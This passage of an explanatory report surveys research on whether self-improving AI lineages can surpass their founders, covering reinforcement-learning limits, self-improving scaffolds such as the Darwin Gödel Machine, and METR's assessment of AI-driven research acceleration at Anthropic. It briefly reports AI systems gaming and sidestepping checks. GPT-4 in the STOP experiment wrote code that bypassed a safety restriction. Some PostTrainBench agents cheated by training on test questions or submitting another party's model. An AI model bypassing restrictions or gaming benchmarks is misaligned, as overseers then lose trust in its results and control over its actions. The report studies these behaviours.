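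On problems with up to 10 steps, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When the researchers trained the model on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the base model could do reliably, pass@128 rose on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. Much harder training problems didn't bring the same gains. The researchers call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", and they think it reconciles the two sides of the dispute, because studies that found no new abilities had mostly used kinds of problems the base model already knew well.

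The base model also needed some experience of each setting. Reinforcement learning on the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, failed if at most 0.1% of the original training data came from that setting. If 1% did, it succeeded even on problems with 20 steps.

The edge of competence moves as a model improves, so a lineage could keep training at each new edge and get far beyond its founder in many small steps. But a skill that the founder lacked completely might stay out of reach. Of the four claims about makers and successors, this best fits the claim that the founder sets a ceiling above its own level.

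#### Combining skills and inventing methods

Researchers disagree about which skills a founder would need. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning can sometimes combine simpler skills that a model already has, so the model doesn't need to have solved the whole problem before. But the paper's review of earlier work also suggests that training mainly makes models better at carrying out solutions, while weak planning stops them from solving less familiar problems.

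*Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to combine skills only if they had already seen some examples of combining them. Models that had seen two linked problems learned to solve chains of three to five, while models that had the separate skills but had seen no linked examples didn't improve at all. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar extension in larger models. After training on pairs of linked problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. Because these are average scores, the models may only have become more reliable at something they could already do occasionally.

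Inventing a new method is harder than combining known ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), training raised a model's accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by almost 70 percentage points, from 13%. On problems that needed a different kind of solution from those in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. AI research sometimes depends on new methods, so this limitation could matter a great deal for a lineage of AGIs. But the result is from mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

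#### A little help from outside

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck on very hard problems because the common algorithms compare a model's attempts at a problem with each other. If every attempt fails, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by giving models a few worked solutions from a teacher, for 20 problems in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning.

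Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. An isolated lineage has no teacher more capable than its own best member. But sixty worked solutions are very little text, so a small amount of outside help could let a lineage escape some of its founder's limits.

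*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the original view. Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the way the network represented errors in reasoning hardly changed. They conclude that training changes which solutions the model tries first, not how it thinks.

Their data fits this only partly, because pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, though that is only about three of the test's 128 problems. The earliest version they examined had already had some reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what the original base model could do.

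Together, these studies suggest that Yue and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that the base model is an upper bound, is too general. Reinforcement learning can add abilities close to those a model already has, but it often destroys others. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, that in many cases these methods succeed only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Nearly all the experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, and there is little comparable public evidence about the largest commercial systems.

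### When checking is easier than solving

A system could supply its own corrections if it were better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, which is plausible for many tasks. For example, finding the two prime factors of a huge number is very hard, but multiplying them to check is quick. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap and finds that one version of it grows with the computing power used to train a model. Larger models may therefore gain more from judging their own work.

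A system's judgement often has the same blind spots as its answers. Suppose that of every 100 answers a model gives to some type of question, 10 are right, 15 are wrong but convincing, and 75 are obviously wrong. The model rejects the obvious errors and trains its child on the other 25 answers. The child is right 40% of the time, up from 10%. But all its remaining errors are convincing ones, so when it judges its own answers it rejects nothing, and the grandchild is no better. A checker that could recognize the convincing errors would have let the child reach 100%.

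Real systems often level off in a similar way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, stops improving them after a few rounds. They add that even agents that rewrite their own code rely on outside benchmarks to keep improving. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved style and terminology more than accuracy.

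Chen and colleagues describe exceptions in newer work, where unaided models were better at revising answers that had to meet explicit conditions, such as a word limit, than at revising open-ended reasoning. They found that nearly all new systems get their feedback from outside the model, for example by running code or looking up sources. They also ranked the checks from formal proof, the most reliable, down to a model's opinion of its own work. Researchers had demonstrated more self-improvement with the more reliable checks.

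### What separates the successes from the failures

| How the child learns | What decides which outputs are good | Does the child surpass its parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the parent's output | Nothing | No, and it gets worse if the original data is lost |
| Playing Go against itself | The rules of the game | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Training on a weaker model's labels | The weaker model | Yes, using knowledge it already had |
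| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | A program that checks answers | Yes in reliability, and sometimes in range |
| Revising its own answers without help | The model itself | Sometimes at first, but gains soon stop |

The availability of a reliable check explains most, but not all, of this pattern. GPT-4 surpassed its weak teacher without one because it had already learned so much from human text. The models that Yue and colleagues studied had an almost perfect check but still lost some of their range. A check can only select among the attempts a system makes, so it doesn't help if none of them ever succeeds. Search solved this problem for AlphaGo Zero, as a teacher did for the models that Cai and colleagues trained.

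The check has to be independent of the system's own opinion, but it can come from within an isolated lineage. A founder could pass on a proof checker, a set of game rules or a computer on which to run programs, all of which would keep working without contact with the world. It couldn't pass on a laboratory, so an isolated lineage is much more likely to surpass its founder in mathematics and programming than in medicine.

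AI research lies somewhere in between. A lineage can train a new design on its own computers and measure how well it performs, but somebody has to choose what to measure. Zenil and colleagues point out that the evaluator may also need to improve for progress to continue across many subjects, and a system that rewrites its own standards can mistake agreement with itself for progress. A founder with poor standards might therefore hold back its successors more than one with poor abilities, because the successors could use good standards to correct weak abilities but would have little they could use to correct poor standards.

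## How far self-improving programs get from different starting points

The most direct test of whether a founder limits its successors is to start lineages from different systems, keep everything else the same and see how far each one gets. Nobody can do this with AGIs yet. The closest experiments put a language model inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that writes the model's prompts, runs the code it produces and decides which answers to keep. In most of these experiments, the model stays frozen and only the scaffold changes. Researchers can vary either part of the starting point, the model or the first scaffold.

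### A program that improves its own improver

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They ran the improver on its own code, then ran each new version on itself. An improver's score depended on how well the code it produced could predict labels that follow a hidden rule, given examples with some errors. Programs did all the checking, and the reported scores came from new instances of the problem.

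With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose in the first few rounds. An improver from the fourth round also did better than the original on five other problems. On one, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on another it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%.

With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 was still the worse starting point. Its ideas were reasonable, but it often implemented them badly. Some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but ruined the much longer improver, and some of its improvers just returned the code they received, which ended the process.

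The stronger model was also more likely to bypass a safety restriction. GPT-4 wrote code that did so in 0.42% of its 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.12% of 10,000 for GPT-3.5. All these models are long out of date, but few other experiments have run the same self-improvement process from several starting models.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires before it changes its own code. They started with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of the 80 rounds went roughly like this:

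1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests determine its score.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run of about two weeks. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have raised the score further.

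In another test, the original agent wrote every change, so the improver never improved. The best score still reached 39.0%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain didn't require a better improver.

The researchers then put other models into the finished scaffolds for SWE-bench and for Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Score with first scaffold | Score with evolved scaffold |
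|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (tested during the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (tested during the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the three models started within 4 points of each other and finished 26.5 points apart. On Polyglot, the gap narrowed from 21.4 points to 6.1. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but on Polyglot the two new models gained only just over one percentage point.

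Neither half shows how a lineage that started with a different model would have turned out, because the researchers didn't repeat the 80 rounds with each model. A run that tested o3-mini on SWE-bench might have produced tools that suited that model better.

In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the scaffold, but the model being tested was o3-mini. Claude's own Polyglot score barely rose in the evolved scaffold, so o3-mini's gain is weak evidence that the agent writing the changes had become a better programmer.

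### A good score and good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving its own code. Later researchers have questioned this. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 addresses a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. It rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40 and its children score 41 and 42, while another scores 35 and its children score 45 and 52. The second agent would be rated higher, even though the first is better at programming.

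A first self-improving program that looks weak in tests might still have very capable successors, and the only sure way to find out is to let it build them.

Other successors let the system change more of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program that the system can edit in full. Task performance and the ability to self-modify no longer need to go together, so the method can extend beyond programming. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves the coding agent alongside a reviewer that gives feedback before the full test.

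It is hard to tell whether any of these systems becomes better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. They recommend checking whether an improver has got better with a "swap test", in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver made this comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It is not a swap test, because by the end the two improvers are working on different systems.

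Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete reruns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their self-improving program three times on Polyglot and averaged 40.7% on the smaller set of tasks used during the search, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That suggests the result wasn't luck, at least for that starting agent.

### Archives, shared discoveries and merged models

The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse when each new agent had to come from the latest working version, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. Its SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%, and its Polyglot score didn't rise at all.

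A third version of the experiment roughly separates the two ways an archive helps. In it, the system always built on the best agent so far and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Being able to go back to the best agent was therefore worth about 17 points over the single line, and occasionally building on weaker agents was worth about another 10. The best final agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a system that discarded every child worse than its parent would not have found it.

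These figures may exaggerate the value of evolving scaffolds. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that compared evolving the scaffold with simply spending more computation on each task, giving both methods the same feedback and budget for running the model. Evolving the scaffold did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

The agents in an archive also have little knowledge to pool, because they all descend from one agent and use the same frozen model. They therefore aren't the kind of group that Alexander's theorem requires. Group-Evolving Agents, a 2026 system also described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, lets agents from different branches contribute to the same improvement step. They can share discoveries, but those discoveries still come from a single starting point.

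Merged models are a better example of a model descended from separate founders. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues combined the weights of a Japanese language model with those of two models trained for mathematics in English. An automated search tried different ways of mixing them and kept those that scored best. The three original models solved between about 10% and 30% of mathematics problems in Japanese, while a merged model solved about 52%.

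The child outperformed all of its parents because the task needed two skills that no parent had in full, like the child of founders A and B in the pooled-knowledge example. But the search only recombined what the parents had learned, and one merge doesn't show that further rounds would keep producing gains.

Sharing can also do harm. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) first built a system with separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed unfinished work to each other as a human team might. They think it failed because unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes. They had more success with eight identical agents that worked separately and shared only their results, at the end of each round.

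### Starting habits that make training work

The experiments described so far changed a scaffold. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that changed the weights of two starting models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

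The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking one's work, abandoning a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed some of these habits before reinforcement learning, and Llama showed them much less often, so the training had less to strengthen in Llama.

They then trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that showed the habits, before giving it the same reinforcement learning. Llama now improved as much as Qwen, even when the worked examples reached wrong answers, so it had been missing the habits and not the solutions. Further training on ordinary mathematical text had a similar effect when the researchers selected text that showed the habits.

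This may be the clearest evidence that a founder can limit its successors in a way that doesn't show in its first scores. It also shows how easily outside help can remove such a limit. But a stronger model wrote the worked examples, and an isolated lineage would have had no such model. The experiment also used one game and very small models, so missing habits may matter less for systems that have learned from much more text.

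The task can matter more than the size of the starting model in determining whether self-training works. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) put Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters through ten rounds of self-training. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model acts by typing commands, both ended well above their starting scores, although some rounds made them worse. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, performance wavered at first and improved noticeably only in later rounds. Neither model improved much at answering questions with a search tool. The comparison is limited because the two models came from the same family and probably behaved similarly.

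### Agents that train other models

A lineage of AGIs would have to do more than rewrite scaffolds, because each member would help train the next. PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests part of this skill. An AI agent gets a small language model that has learned only to predict text. The agent has ten hours on one powerful chip to get the model's score on a given benchmark as high as possible, and it chooses the data and the training method.

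In the first published results, the small models that the best agent trained averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. The agents sometimes did better on a narrow goal. One trained a small model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for the developer's version. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had trained.

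Newer agents have probably improved on these averages. As in Conitzer's trial, the models were small and the training time was short, so a low score does not establish an upper limit on what an agent could build.

*EvoMaster* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which an agent had to improve a model with 4 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first version scored zero on a trial test because its answers were in the wrong format. The agent detected the problem and changed the training examples, and the model eventually scored 30.1%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so most of the improvement came from getting the model to answer in the right format.

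Agents also seem to prefer building on their best model to starting over. According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.4 continued training their best model so far 322 times and restarted from the original model only 133 times. Continuing takes much less compute, but it resembles the single line of descent that worked badly for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents were also poor at some specialized steps. Annealing, a final stage of training that usually uses selected data and a falling learning rate, helped in only 5 of their 119 attempts.

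Shi and colleagues at Amazon ran a larger experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. People set up the training software and left the agents to run four rounds over several weeks. In each round, seven agents tried different changes to the data or training method, and an eighth repeated the standard method to measure random variation. Another agent read the results and planned the next round. The external score came from the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition.

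| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. In round 3, it found ways to raise the internal score that hardly helped on the leaderboard, so it looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to do the research, not just a better training method. This is some evidence that a system can correct a poor standard, but this one could do so only because it had a better standard, the leaderboard, to compare against. It also consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so the final score isn't a completely independent test.

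The experiment shows that agents can improve the training of a fairly large model, but it isn't a lineage in this report's sense, because no trained model went on to do the training. Every round restarted from the same original model, and only the plan and its lessons carried over. The researchers also used the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human results to compare these with, so the effect of a different starting model is unknown. They haven't repeated the 30-billion-parameter run.

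### Is there an introspection threshold?

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed a version of von Neumann's critical size for language models. They suggest that a system can keep improving itself without outside support only if it can introspect, by which they mean simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. A system below this threshold might improve only partially, improve only with outside help, or get worse.

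The argument has three steps:

1. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself as well as working parts.
2. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved shows that programs can have this structure. A program can obtain its own complete code and then do anything computable with it, such as print it, run it in simulation or change it.
3. A system that is to improve any part of itself must therefore be able to recover and modify an adequate description of that part. For a bare language model, this includes its weights and the mechanism that runs them.

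Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that current models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but nothing shows that they can fully access their own workings or change them. The researchers stress that this is a judgement about how the models are built and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They also have no numerical scale for the threshold, so nobody can yet measure how close a system is to it.

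Kleene's theorem can't supply such a scale, because even tiny programs can print their own code, and most of them can't improve anything. A self-description therefore isn't enough for self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero improved enormously without any description of itself, using a fixed training method and the rules of Go, which counts against the claim that introspection is necessary. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could reply that people designed that method and the program couldn't change it. Their threshold would then limit how independent a lineage can be more than how intelligent it can become.

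Self-improvement tends to stop after a few rounds, which some people cite as evidence that current systems lack the introspection needed to keep improving. Unreliable checks on whether each change helped would produce the same pattern, and better checks have often produced larger gains without any change in introspection. An AGI with limited introspection might also be able to improve itself by studying a copy of itself, much as researchers study a model from outside. To do this, the first AGIs would need to be good researchers, which takes more than access to their own weights.

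### A five-level scale

Another 2026 proposal, Duan and colleagues' September preprint *The Last AI Built by Humans*, classifies systems by how much of the improvement process they carry out. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarizes its five levels as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, which adds that the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

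The scale is useful for comparing claims. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its system, which builds up skills for robots, in the first three levels and explicitly doesn't claim the fifth. But a higher level doesn't imply a more capable system. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 rewrote its own improver, which sounds like the top level, but its results got worse. A system that only carried out instructions could help people build a far more capable successor. The level a founder starts at may affect how much human help its lineage needs, but it doesn't determine how capable the lineage can become.

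Few systems have come close to improving themselves fully independently. Chen, Wang and Qu found that nearly all the papers in their survey are about systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, usually with people checking the results.

### A threshold, a gradual effect or convergence?

The 2023 experiment's results look most like a threshold, since GPT-4 improved and the weaker models declined, but three models are too few to distinguish a sharp boundary from a gradual one. A few GPT-3.5 runs succeeded, which suggests that better models succeed more often rather than that success suddenly becomes possible.

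A small difference in ability can decide whether a lineage improves or declines. Suppose a model makes one change per round and keeps every change, with a good change adding 4 points and a bad one subtracting 2. A model whose changes are good 30% of the time loses 0.2 points per round on average, while one whose changes are good 40% of the time gains 0.4. After 50 rounds, the first is on average 10 points down and the second is 20 points up. If a reliable test rejects the bad changes, the models gain an average of 1.2 and 1.6 points per round, and there is no longer a success rate below which a lineage declines.

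The threshold in this example depends on the whole process, not only on the starting program. This fits the results of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the same starting agent barely improved when each version was built only from the one before, but more than doubled its score when new versions could be built from an archive of earlier ones. A weak starting program with good tests and a record of its ancestors might therefore have better descendants than a strong one without them.

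There is also limited evidence that how far self-improvement gets depends gradually on the starting model. With the same evolved scaffold, o3-mini scored 33.0% on SWE-bench and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5%, so the choice of model clearly mattered. But both scores came from putting the models in a finished scaffold, not from separate self-improvement runs starting from each model.

Convergence has the least support. Llama caught up with Qwen, but only after outside help. The Polyglot scores moved closer together, but mostly because a scaffold that had evolved around o3-mini did little for other models. Most of these experiments also stopped after a planned number of rounds, and running them for 8,000 rounds instead of 80 might bring distant lineages together or separate close ones.

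The results don't support the parent limit on task performance, because many agents outscored their parents and merged models outscored all of theirs. The results fit the idea that the founder sets a ceiling on its descendants' performance, but they fit almost as well with the idea that the founder only delays their progress.

### What a frozen model can show about new models

A scaffold can only help a frozen model make better use of abilities it already has. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) formalizes this limit. However much an agent edits its own code or adds to its archive, a single fixed program with access to the same model and the same feedback could simulate the whole process. The agent can therefore solve only problems that a fixed program with those resources could also solve.

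That class is very large, so the result still permits enormous improvement, as Bringsjord's objection to Chalmers does. The practical limit is probably much lower. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say their system is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM", meaning the frozen foundation model.

In a lineage of AGIs, the model would change too, and a new model might gain a lot from an inherited scaffold or almost nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points from one evolved scaffold and 1.2 from the other. A scaffold that makes up for one model's weakness may be useless to a successor that doesn't have it.

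A limit on what a scaffold can do with one model doesn't necessarily limit later generations of AGIs. A successor could also replace the scaffold more easily than any other part, since the Darwin Gödel Machine rebuilt its own in two weeks. The first AGIs' habits, training data and standards for judging success might be much harder for later AGIs to replace, and these experiments have varied them least.

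## How much AI systems now contribute to their successors

Experiments with frozen models leave out the new model itself, which is the biggest change between generations at a commercial laboratory. Earlier models now help to build it, but outsiders rarely see how much. In the most detailed account so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier pace, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

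People could take AI's current contributions to its successors as evidence that AI speeds up human-led work, that AI produces a better successor than humans would have built, or that each successor is better than the last at building AI. Only the third would be recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's strict sense.

### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

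The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That figure depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave a lower figure because it left out newer models the company hadn't released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists the results of METR's other analyses.

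| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5, without them | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The unreleased models matter because they are the latest points on the graph. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

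METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The METR staff on the project disagreed, but most settled on a pace of about 2. They wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index gives too much weight to tasks whose answers are easy to check. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score near the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant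 to AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, with about 0.72 due to AI and 0.18 due to everything else. On this simple reading, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace.

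Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. However, researchers described "signs of life", which suggest that it could do so soon.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas for algorithms, and found no significant ones. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

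### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its general conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

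Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

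His reason is plausible, since a list of the most effective ways to accelerate AI research would help competitors. But the redactions hide METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The index results behind the figure of 1.9 are public, but that figure is less important for judging how much one generation contributes to the next.

The assessment had other limits. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

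### Had Anthropic's progress doubled?

A doubling matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that it promises to adopt as its models become more capable, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold under two conditions:

- Overall progress is going, or Anthropic expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
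- AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report.

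In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

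In November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic already has.

The evidence can't show whether the figure is just above or just below 2. The baselines also differ. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster in some earlier period, its current pace would be a smaller multiple of that earlier pace.

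METR had disagreed with Anthropic over such evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence suggested that the models of the time couldn't automate research in any important field.

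### AI-written code and AI-led research

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared software in May. It also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

Researchers also have to choose questions, plan experiments and interpret results, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found that, in all of them, coding agents alone at least double what each researcher gets done. For example, suppose code has a weight of one third in determining research output, and everything else has a weight of two thirds. Eight times the code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

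This assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written before 2025. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the gain is smaller. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a share of tasks doesn't show how much those tasks matter. If AI takes over a thousand routine experiments while people still decide which new architecture to try, it could lead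 a very high share of the work without having designed the successor.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports "making strong progress" toward its published target of building an AI researcher by March 2028. The target doesn't measure what OpenAI's current models contribute.

### How much faster the researchers are working

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

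Better evidence is hard to get. In notes on a survey of AI users, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Experiments that compare developers working with and without AI avoid this problem but have others. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had declined to take part in such an experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI may therefore have stayed out, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but couldn't reliably say by how much.

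Cotra argues that a large gain in productivity is what a doubled pace should lead people to expect:

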